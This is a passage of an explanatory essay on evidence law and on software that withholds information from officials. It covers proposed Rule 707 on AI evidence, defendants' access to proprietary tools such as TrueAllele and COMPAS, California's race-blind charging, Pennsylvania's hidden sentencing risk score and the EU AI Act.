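Major revisions may require another round of comment, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Proposals can also face intervention in the last steps. Furman reports that all but one of the fifteen public comments on his committee's Rule 609 proposal strongly supported it and that the committee approved it by seven votes to two, but the executive arm of the Judicial Conference still intervened.

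Congress has the most control over privileges, since a rule that creates, abolishes or changes one has no effect without an Act of Congress. This requirement reflects a dispute over the original rules. Goode recounts in *The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* that the Supreme Court's version would have dropped the traditional privileges for patients' talks with their doctors and for confidences between spouses. Congress rejected that proposal and also narrowed the Court's rule on earlier statements that contradict a witness's testimony. The amendment due in December 2026 largely restores the Court's 1972 version of that rule.

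An open process doesn't give everyone equal influence. The Justice Department and defence lawyers both watched the drafting of the original rules closely, and each protested when a change might help the other side. The drafters left the character rule largely unchanged, although the Supreme Court had called this body of law "archaic" and "grotesque" in *Michelson*. They wrote that people who wanted to relax the rule in civil cases had not met the burden of persuasion. Jurors, whose supposed weaknesses are the reason for many of these rules, have no seat on the committee and no organisation to write letters for them.

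### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's main AI proposal addressed a gap in Rule 702, which requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid this test by giving the jury an AI system's output without calling an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. The draft of Rule 707 that the committee published in August 2025 would have held such "machine-generated" evidence to the same standards as an expert's opinion. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains.

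The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft rule in both the advisory committee and the Standing Committee. By May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department predicted in a letter that the rule would have "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, read literally, "machine-generated" covers any computer printout. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would make it harder to use surveillance footage and location data, which courts have long admitted. Other critics thought the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI output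 without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and drops the phrase "machine-generated". A party would have to give the other side reasonable notice, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note lists questions for the judge, including these:

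- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can anyone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated the system, and do they and the opposing party have access to it?
- Does the opposing party know enough about how and why it works?

The committee then put off a decision so that technical experts could examine the new draft. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that at panels in Boston on October 15, the experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported on November 3 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 was thus still a draft in early November 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version could take effect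 for more than three years.

That is very slow for a technology whose developers release new versions every few months. But the delay was useful, because outsiders found a serious flaw in the draft's central term before it could bind anyone.

Rule 707 wouldn't help if software hid a defendant's risk score from the judge. The redraft covers AI evidence that a party presents at trial. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply when a judge decides on bail or a sentence, so she can already consult a risk score without anyone first proving it reliable. Still, the questions in the committee's note would be good to ask about a system that hides scores.

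### One ruling, from motion to appeal

Suppose the burglary defendant wants to call a barmaid. She will testify that another customer confessed to her that he had burgled the house, and that this customer has since disappeared. Before the trial, the prosecutor files a motion to exclude her testimony as hearsay. The defence lawyer answers that it falls under an exception for statements that expose an absent speaker to criminal punishment.

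The judge hears the argument without the jury. The exception requires supporting signs that the statement is trustworthy, and the defence must show her that the exception's conditions are more likely than not met. (Courts have applied this standard since a 1987 Supreme Court decision, and Furman's committee has proposed writing it into Rule 104.) The judge finds too little support for the customer's story and excludes it.

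To preserve the issue for appeal under Rule 103, the defence lawyer must tell the court what the jury would have heard, unless the substance of the excluded evidence is already obvious. This is called an offer of proof. The judge may have the barmaid answer questions while the jurors are out of the room, and the court reporter takes down her answers. If the judge had admitted the testimony, the prosecutor would have had to object in time and state his grounds. The judge must also, as far as practicable, prevent anyone from hinting at inadmissible evidence in front of the jury. The jurors therefore know nothing about the barmaid's story, while the defendant and the lawyers on both sides know what she would have said and why the judge excluded it.

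If the jury convicts, the defendant can appeal, and the appeals judges can read the offer of proof. They usually ask whether the trial judge abused her discretion, not whether they would have ruled the same way, and they won't overturn the verdict for a mistake that didn't affect a substantial right. If the defence lawyer didn't make an offer of proof, the appeals court will normally correct only a plain error.

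Some rulings largely escape review. In *Luce v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can't appeal a ruling that lets the prosecutor use his criminal record to attack his honesty unless he testifies. A defendant who stays silent because of the ruling therefore can't challenge it, which Furman says makes such appeals rare. Prosecutors in federal cases can sometimes appeal an exclusion before trial, but they can't appeal an acquittal.

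The jury's reasoning is even better protected from review. Rule 606(b) generally stops jurors from testifying about their deliberations when someone challenges the verdict. The Supreme Court made an exception for racial bias in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), and Furman's committee has decided not to add it to the rule's text. An American appeals court can therefore review a judge's decision to keep evidence from the jury, but it can hardly ever review how the jury used the evidence it received.

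### Constitutional limits on exclusion and secrecy

A court can apply an evidence rule correctly and still deny a defendant a fair trial. In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), Leon Chambers was on trial for murdering a policeman. Another man, Gable McDonald, had signed a confession and later withdrawn it. He had also told three friends, on separate occasions, that he was the killer. Chambers called him as a witness and read the signed confession to the jury, but McDonald repudiated it. Under Mississippi's "voucher" rule, a party couldn't challenge the honesty of a witness it had called, so Chambers's lawyer couldn't cross-examine him. The trial judge also excluded the friends' accounts as hearsay.

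The Supreme Court held that the two rulings together had denied Chambers a fair trial. Other evidence supported McDonald's statements to his friends, and he was in court to answer questions about them. Goode notes that the federal rules of 1975 abolished the voucher rule and extended a hearsay exception to statements that expose the speaker to criminal punishment, so two years later a federal court would have had better grounds to admit this evidence.

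In *Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006), the state's forensic evidence pointed to Bobby Lee Holmes as the man who had attacked and killed an 86-year-old woman. Holmes said the police had mishandled some of the evidence and planted the rest. He offered witnesses who had seen another man near her home that morning, and others who said this man had admitted the crime or acknowledged that Holmes was innocent. The state's courts excluded this testimony under a rule that barred evidence of another person's guilt if the prosecution's forensic evidence was strong.

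In *Holmes*, a unanimous Supreme Court found the rule arbitrary because nobody can tell how strong a defence is by looking only at the prosecution's evidence, particularly when the defence is that this evidence is unreliable. The Court accepted that judges may exclude defence evidence for ordinary reasons such as confusion or unfair prejudice, so the decision forbids arbitrary rules of exclusion but does not entitle defendants to present everything they want.

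In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a jury recommended life imprisonment for Daniel Gardner, who had killed his wife, but the judge sentenced him to death. The judge relied partly on a report with a confidential section that he hadn't shown to Gardner's lawyers. That section was also missing from the record sent to the state's highest court. The US Supreme Court set the sentence aside because Gardner had had no chance to deny or explain the information. Florida had argued that its judges could be trusted to handle such reports responsibly. The main opinion rejected this argument because it treated the defence lawyer's participation as unnecessary, when a lawyer might show that the information is wrong or means something else.

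These cases only partly cover a hidden risk score. If the software shows the judge a high score, *Gardner* supports showing it to the defendant too, though it concerned a death sentence and courts may not extend it to bail. If the software hides the score, the judge can't rely on it, so *Gardner* doesn't apply directly. *Chambers* and *Holmes* seem closer when the hidden score is low and might have freed the defendant. But the defendants in those cases knew about the evidence they wanted the jury to hear, and they offered it at criminal trials. A defendant can't offer a score he doesn't know exists, so any right to use it would help him little unless he is told about it.

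### The same questions for a learned policy

The following table compares a federal rule with an advice policy for which the court has made no special arrangements.

| Question | Federal rule of evidence | Learned advice policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Committees, the Supreme Court and Congress | A developer, by choosing the training data, the label and the cut-off |
| What can outsiders read? | The text, the official notes and published rulings | Possibly only a general description |
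| What does the affected person learn? | His lawyer knows what the judge excluded and usually why | Possibly nothing |
| What record is there? | A transcript, with any offer of proof | A log, if the developer has built one |
| Who reviews a decision to withhold? | A higher court, if the defence objected and the case allows an appeal | Nobody, unless the court appoints someone |
| How does it change? | By public amendment or new rulings, over years | By retraining, perhaps overnight |

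The developer's choices can matter as much as the wording of a rule. The label in Noti and Chen's training data favoured estimates that made people more lenient. A legislature might want a policy with that effect, but it would expect to debate it first. Noti and Chen published their method, so other researchers can find such side effects, but a company selling a similar product may publish much less.

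Even a published policy may give a lawyer little to argue about. She can read Rule 404 and explain why a relocked skylight proves identity and not bad character, but Noti and Chen's policy is a set of decision trees with no stated reason for hiding a score. She could learn something by changing the inputs, for example to see whether the policy would have shown her client's score if he had missed one court date instead of two. To do this, she needs his original inputs and the version of the policy that the court used.

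Retraining makes that harder. Suppose the system hides a man's score in March and the developer retrains the policy in April. If his lawyer challenges the decision in June, she may be able to test only the April version, which might have shown the score. The court could solve this by requiring the developer to keep every version and to log each hidden score with its inputs and the policy's output. The log would be a kind of automatic offer of proof. The man's lawyer could receive it after the judge's decision without affecting what the judge saw when deciding.

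### When owners refuse access

Courts often let developers keep a program's workings secret, even when prosecutors use the results. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

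In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court reasoned that published articles and patents already described TrueAllele's method, and that scientists had validated it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court looked at who had done the validation. The program's developer, who had a financial interest in it, was an author of six of the seven studies the state relied on, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The court ordered access to the code.

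The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a similar program. Its code had shown that it left out some of the less informative DNA data, a step that the published method didn't mention and that could make a suspect look guiltier. The defence knew this only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the code disclosed. Cen and colleagues point out that a defendant needs evidence of a problem to get access to the system, but needs that access to find the evidence. A man who suspects that an advice policy wrongly hid his score would face the same difficulty, and unless he was notified, he might not even suspect it.

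In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, although the defendant couldn't examine how the company calculated it. The court thought it was enough that he could see the score, check the answers and records that went into it, and dispute them. A policy that hides scores from everyone would have prevented him from seeing the score at all.

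An institution can also argue that a system makes no decisions if it only arranges information. Cen and colleagues give the example of *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), in which Canadian authorities described their immigration software, Chinook, as a way to display applicants' information to visa officers. The display could include a risk score from another program, and officers could pick reasons for refusing a visa from a ready-made list. A court that hides risk scores could make the same argument, since the judge always makes the final decision. The argument is weak if the court adopted the policy to change what judges decide.

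Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when people don't know why a system has acted against them. From 2013 to 2015, its software, MiDAS, accused people of claiming benefits fraudulently, often without human review. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court considered a lawsuit against agency officials and companies that worked on the system. According to the complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage, MiDAS sent people questionnaires that didn't explain why they were suspected of fraud, and automatically treated a missing reply as a sign of fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits. When the agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fully automated accusations, it found about 93% were wrong.

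Victims also sued the state in its own courts. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages for a violation of their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that year. These victims knew that something had gone wrong because the agency had demanded money from them, but a man who stays in jail because software hid his low score from the judge knows only that the judge decided against him.

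Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access to a system can often replace another, so an expert who can run the system many times and read its logs may learn as much as one who reads the source code. They propose that courts settle disputes over access by considering relevance, proportionality and reasonable alternatives. For an advice policy, a log and a working copy of the right version would probably meet most of a defence lawyer's needs, and the company could keep its code secret. A court can require the log and the working copy in its contract when it buys a risk tool, but a defendant who encounters the tool later has no such power.

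### Is judicial discretion any easier to contest?

A defender of learned policies could reply that this comparison makes the courts look better than they are. Judges have wide discretion under Rule 403, and appeals courts seldom overrule them. In *United States v. Long* (1978), a federal appeals court said that judicial restraint is most desirable when reviewing such rulings. Clearer rules don't always bind judges either. Goode writes that courts often cite the permitted purposes in Rule 404, such as proving intent, to admit evidence that really works by showing bad character. A learned policy, by contrast, normally gives the same output for the same inputs, and its developer can test it on thousands of invented cases before it affects anybody.

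A defendant can't reliably predict a Rule 403 ruling by reading the rule, because two judges can reach opposite rulings and both be safe from reversal. An AI system's policy for withholding information is more consistent than a group of judges, at least until the developer retrains the system. But consistency doesn't help the defendant if the system repeats a mistake or lacks a fact that his lawyer would have mentioned.

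The number of reversals also understates the effect of review. The defence can change the judge's mind by arguing before the ruling, and appeal figures don't count those successes. A single successful appeal can also affect many later trials. After *Old Chief*, a federal prosecutor in a similar case generally had to accept the defendant's admission in place of the full record. In *Sprint/United Management Co. v. Mendelsohn* (2008), the Supreme Court sent a case back because the trial judge might have excluded a whole category of evidence automatically, and it said that Rule 403 requires attention to the facts of each case.

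Because courts leave public records, outsiders can find patterns of error even when individual defendants lose. Furman's committee read the case law and discovered how often courts misapplied Rule 609, although *Luce* had made appeals rare.

Exclusions made by software could be easier to study than those made by courts. A complete log would cover every hidden score, whereas published opinions cover only a small, unrepresentative share of evidence rulings. Researchers could use the log to check whether the policy hides low scores more often for one group of defendants than for another, and could repeat the check after each retraining. But the court would have to require the log and let people outside the company read it.

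## How do existing public rules limit what algorithms show to officials?

Several governments already regulate what software may show an official, and some of their rules deliberately hide information. California requires prosecutors to decide whether a case deserves a charge before they learn the suspect's race. Pennsylvania calculates a risk score for people awaiting sentence but keeps it from the judge. Wisconsin judges may see such a score, along with written warnings. Neither these rules nor the European Union's AI Act clearly entitles an affected person to learn about advice that software withheld from the official in their case.

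### Charging decisions without the suspect's race

Since January 1, 2025, California prosecutors have had to review criminal cases twice, unless their office excludes that type of crime. Section 741 of the state's Penal Code, which Counsel Stack reprints, sets out the procedure:

1. A computer program, or staff who have no part in charging the case, remove details that directly identify the race of any suspect, victim or witness.
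2. A prosecutor who doesn't know those details reads the redacted report and decides whether the case should be charged at all.
3. The case then gets a full review with the unredacted reports and all the other evidence, and the prosecutor chooses the actual charges.
4. If the two answers differ, the prosecutor records the change and explains it.

The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) list stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour as the details to remove, and allow offices to remove other clues too. The guidelines also require the same prosecutor to do both reviews, so she has to explain any change from her own first answer.

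Hiding race is easier to justify than hiding a risk score, because race isn't supposed to affect the decision to charge at all. Souter had the same concern in *Old Chief*, that a fact would lead to a decision on an improper basis. But race can also be evidence. In an example from the guidelines, a robbery victim describes his attacker's race and clothes, and the police then detain a man who matches on both. The redacted version keeps the clothes and drops the race, so the prosecutor can't see that the man's race also matches. She learns this at the second review. Offices may also exclude hate crimes, where race is often central, from this process, along with homicides, domestic violence and several other categories, and must give the list of exclusions to anyone who asks.

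A defendant can find out that a prosecutor changed her mind, and why, but only by asking after his sentencing or after the dismissal of all charges, when it is too late to use the information against the charge. He may not learn much from the explanation either, since the guidelines let offices provide a menu of ready-made reasons, such as a video that revealed a legal defence. The data that counties must collect for researchers could be more useful, because it includes the race of suspects whose cases changed between the two reviews. Researchers can use it to check whether prosecutors reverse themselves against black suspects more often than against white ones.

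### Does the redaction hide race?

The law followed experiments by individual offices. The California Legislature's *CA AB2778*, an earlier version of the bill, mentions a system in Yolo County, and the Harvard Computational Policy Lab's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* names San Francisco as another pilot site. *Blind Justice* (2021) describes the algorithm that Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues built for one large district attorney's office. It replaced each name with a label such as "Victim 1", so that prosecutors could still follow who did what. It also removed hair and eye colour, neighbourhoods, and the names of police officers, because prosecutors may remember where an officer works. It was designed to keep phrases like "black jacket".

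To test it, they measured how well someone could still guess whether a case involved a black suspect. The AUC, a standard measure of prediction, is the chance of correctly telling a random case with a black suspect from a random case without one, so blind guessing scores 50%. A statistical model scored 92% with the full case details and 75% with the redacted report. It scored 63% from the alleged crimes alone, which a prosecutor has to know. A member of the research team who read pairs of redacted reports scored 70%.

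Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested a newer tool called bc2, which uses a large language model. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Of California's 58 counties, 29 said they used bc2 and 17 used something else. Five admitted that they weren't complying with the law, and seven didn't answer. (Section 741 tells each office to develop its own version. San Bernardino County District Attorney staff built one and began with a single police agency's cases. In Los Angeles, a memo by Katz (2025), in *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*, scheduled the change for two months after the deadline.)

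In 3.3% of the narratives in a sample of police reports from across the country, bc2 left in at least one detail that California requires offices to remove. Walia and colleagues then asked whether removing everything on the state's list would hide race. They had a language model rate the clues in each report and trained a statistical model to predict from those ratings whether the arrested person was non-white. Within a county, the statistical model's AUC was 82% for unredacted reports and 70% for reports with only the items on the state's list removed. Also removing locations, hairstyles and eye colour, as bc2 does, reduced it to 63%. With only the basic facts a prosecutor can't avoid knowing, it was 53%.

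So even perfect compliance with the law would leave prosecutors a fair number of clues to a suspect's race. The researchers developed bc2 themselves, and an experienced prosecutor may be better or worse at guessing race than their model. Still, the researchers could find this weakness because the state publishes its list. They also warn that in a county where most suspects come from a disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that every redacted suspect does. Jurors create the same problem when they guess at what a judge has excluded.

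### What happened to charging decisions

In the pilot that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ran from about September 2019 to March 2020, prosecutors completed more than 400 reviews of redacted reports. They eventually charged 57% of these cases, compared with 52% of the others. The researchers couldn't fully randomise which cases got a redacted review, so they adjusted for differences between the cases. After adjustment, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with redaction, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.6 to 1.4. The researchers had found little sign of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions, so there may have been nothing for redaction to correct. The pilot can't show what redaction would do in an office where prosecutors are biased.

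The prosecutors' first and final decisions show how much the rest of the file mattered:

| First decision, from the redacted report | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or probably charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss or probably dismiss | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases, about a third, and nearly twice as often in the suspect's favour as against him. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Prosecutors may be harsher towards people whose personal details they can't see. They may expect the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it does. Or they may choose "charge" when unsure, so that they won't later have to explain charging someone they had first wanted to release.

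If the first decisions had been final, the office would have charged 95 people whose cases it dropped after the second review, and dropped 49 cases that it went on to charge. Permanently withholding the information could have left those first decisions in place. The reversals don't measure the influence of race, because the second review also added photographs, videos and new reports.

A much larger trial should provide more evidence about bias. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered it publicly as *Blind Justice*, almost the same title as the earlier paper. They planned to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to ordinary or race-blind review. They expected about an 81% chance of detecting the effect if black and Hispanic suspects were charged at a rate 2.75 percentage points higher than others and redaction removed 90% of that gap. In September 2026, Walia and colleagues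 wrote that a randomised trial had recently ended, but they gave no results.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists use a similar order of work for a different reason. In 2004 FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's Inspector General later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards from Mayfield's prints, seeing features in the blurred Madrid print that weren't there.

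In 2008 a group of scientists led by Dan Krane proposed sequential unmasking as a remedy for DNA evidence. The examiner interprets the crime scene sample and writes down her conclusions before she sees the suspect's DNA profile. A later version by Itiel Dror and colleagues, linear sequential unmasking, extends this to other kinds of comparison and limits how far the examiner may revise her first analysis after seeing the suspect's sample.

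The examiner eventually needs the suspect's profile to make the comparison, but she never needs to know that he has confessed. If the confession makes her more confident of a match, and the jury hears about both the match and the confession, the jurors will count the confession twice, much like Lempert's juror with the two fingerprints. A laboratory can prevent this by having a case manager read the whole file and pass on only what the examiner needs. This separates screening from deciding, as Wistrich and colleagues recommend for judges.

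Laboratories adopt sequential unmasking as a working procedure, so a defendant usually has no right to insist on it. If the laboratory does use it, his lawyer can compare the notes the examiner made before and after she saw the defendant's sample, and question her in court about any feature she noticed only afterwards. A risk tool that records a judge's tentative decision before showing her the score would leave a comparable record.

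### A score the judge never sees

Pennsylvania's rule comes closest to the hidden risk score in the earlier examples. A 2010 law required the state's Commission on Sentencing to adopt an instrument that would help judges choose sentences by estimating an offender's risk of committing another crime. In April 2018 the commission expected to adopt the instrument that June, but critics objected to the design, and the commission published two more proposals instead.

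The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) describes how the commission revised its instrument after five public hearings in December 2018 and a review by master's students at Carnegie Mellon University. The November 2018 version would have given judges a summary with the offender's risk score, the factors behind it, the reoffending rate for each score, and a risk category. The commission dropped a separate scale for crimes against people, because fewer than 5% of offenders went on to commit one and the scale wrongly flagged too many others. It also raised the threshold for "high risk", which cut the share of offenders in that category from about 16% to slightly less than 5%. Critics at the hearings raised constitutional objections to counting a person's sex, but the commission kept sex as a factor because removing it would have classed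 more women as high risk.

The biggest change came from the Pennsylvania Bar Association, whose delegates voted unanimously to urge the commission to reject the instrument. The association added that if the point was to get judges better reports on offenders, judges didn't need to see the risk assessments, because a score could trigger a report without being shown to them. It also suggested prohibiting the lawyers from telling the judge the result. The commission had aimed for "complete transparency" until then, but it adopted the idea of hiding the score.

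The final rule, in the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, puts the note "Additional Information Recommended" on the judge's form if the offender is low risk or high risk, but not if he is a typical risk. The note doesn't show the judge whether the risk is low or high. Courts have had to use the instrument since July 1, 2020, except in drunk driving cases, according to the Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*.

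The bar association thought that a concrete number would be prejudicial, and the commission's own figures partly support this worry. In a test on 45,852 past offenders, the instrument rated 77% of those who reoffended as high risk, but also 36% of those who didn't. A high rating therefore roughly doubles the odds of reoffending, which makes it about as strong a piece of evidence as the old burglary conviction in the earlier calculation. Only about a third of the whole group reoffended, so even among those rated high risk, only 52% did. A judge who took "high risk" to mean that a man would probably reoffend could easily give the rating too much weight.

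But a judge can still infer something from the note. According to the commission's figures, after the threshold changed, about 16% of offenders were in the low category and under 5% in the high one, so at least three in four notes should concern someone at low risk. A judge can usually guess from the offender's record which category applies. The fuller report may also discuss risk directly, because it is based on an approach that considers both an offender's risk and his needs. And the rule only encourages courts to obtain the extra information, so if a court doesn't, the judge gets neither the score nor the report that was meant to replace it.

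The rule can be public even when the score is hidden from the judge. The published proposal included the scale, which assigns points for each factor, and the reoffending rate for every score, so a defence lawyer could work out her client's score by hand. She would also know that the judge hadn't seen it, because the same rule applies to everyone. If a learned policy hid scores only in some cases, she couldn't be sure whether the judge had seen her client's.

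The legislature also had the chance to object. An instrument the commission adopts takes effect 90 days after publication unless both houses vote to reject it, a procedure similar to the one for federal rules of evidence.

### A visible score and a secret method

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see a defendant's COMPAS score, which rates the risk of reoffending, but required a warning about it. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated his risk as high, and the trial judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to prison.

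The court upheld the sentence but required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings that the company treats its method as a trade secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should. The report also had to disclose that nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's population and that its makers hadn't designed it for sentencing. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that would support the sentence without it.

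The Loomis rule is essentially a limiting instruction addressed to a judge. She may use the score for some purposes, such as setting the terms of supervision, but must ignore it when choosing the length of the sentence. Judges in the experiments by Wistrich and colleagues often failed at tasks like this. Because the warnings are the same for every defendant, she can't use them to tell whether the score in front of her is misleading. Requiring independent reasons doesn't help much if she can find them for whatever sentence the score has already led her to favor. The trial judge later said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody could test that.

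The *Loomis* warnings apply to scores that appear in a report, so they do not cover a score that the software leaves out.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the systems and the people who supply and use them. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include helping a judge to interpret facts and apply the law to them, so they probably cover a tool for pretrial release. Four articles matter here:

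- Article 13: the provider must give the deploying institution instructions that explain the system's abilities, limits and accuracy, and how to interpret its output.
- Article 14: people who oversee the system must be able to understand its output, guard against automation bias, and disregard or override what it recommends.
- Article 26: deploying institutions must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.
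- Article 86: someone whom a decision seriously affects, and who thinks it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the institution to explain the system's role if it took the decision on the basis of the system's output.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as court tools, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little practical use before the duties apply.

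None of the four articles requires a system to show the official everything it calculates. Article 14 could support hiding some advice, since withholding a misleading score is one way to guard against automation bias. But a judge can't override a recommendation she never received. Article 13 is a more promising limit, because a court can't interpret a missing score correctly unless it knows from the instructions that the system sometimes hides scores. However, the defendant doesn't receive those instructions, and they describe the system in general rather than his case.

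Article 86 may not help a defendant whose low score the system hid from the judge, though it seems the most relevant provision. The court could find that the judge didn't base her decision on any output, because she saw none. His lawyer could argue that the system's decision to withhold the score was itself an output, because it works rather like a recommendation that the judge keep her first answer. That argument is reasonable, since the Act's definition of an AI system includes decisions as well as predictions among its outputs. But a defendant can't count on it until a court accepts it, and he would first have to suspect that a hidden score existed. The logs might contain the score, but Article 86 gives him a right to an explanation, not access to the logs.

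### When to reveal what was hidden

| Arrangement | Who wrote the rule | What the official doesn't see at first | Does she see it later? | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California charging | Legislature and state Department of Justice | Race, names and skin colour | Yes, before the final decision | Reasons for any change, and data for researchers |
| Sequential unmasking | Scientists and laboratories | The suspect's sample and irrelevant facts about the case | The sample, but not the irrelevant facts | The examiner's notes from each stage |
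| Pennsylvania sentencing | A state commission, after public hearings | Risk score and category | No | A note on the sentencing form |
| *Loomis* | State supreme court | How the company calculates the score | No | The score and the warnings |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | Whatever the system doesn't show | The Act doesn't say | Logs, for at least six months |

California's method avoids the main drawback of permanent withholding because the official sees everything before she makes her final decision. This also weakens its protection, since a biased prosecutor who learns the suspect's race can reverse her first answer if she can think of an acceptable explanation. The method works best if she would be embarrassed to have no good explanation. If the method were applied to a risk tool, the judge would see every score after recording a tentative decision. Noti and Chen's participants did almost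 as well under that arrangement as when a learned policy hid some of the scores.

A court could reveal a hidden score once the judge's decision is final, but this helps the defendant only if he can still act on it. A man in jail before trial can often ask for a new bail hearing, so a low score that reached his lawyer the next day could do a lot to help him get released. California discloses its records after sentencing, when the same score would come too late to get him out before trial.

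Revealing scores later may also change the judge's first decision. If she knows that a hidden score will become public, she may detain a man in case it turns out to be high, much as the prosecutors in the pilot may have chosen "charge" to avoid an awkward explanation. The system hid the score because it predicted that the first judge would misuse it. A second judge who sees it at a new hearing might misuse it too, so she would also need to know how often the tool is wrong in similar cases.
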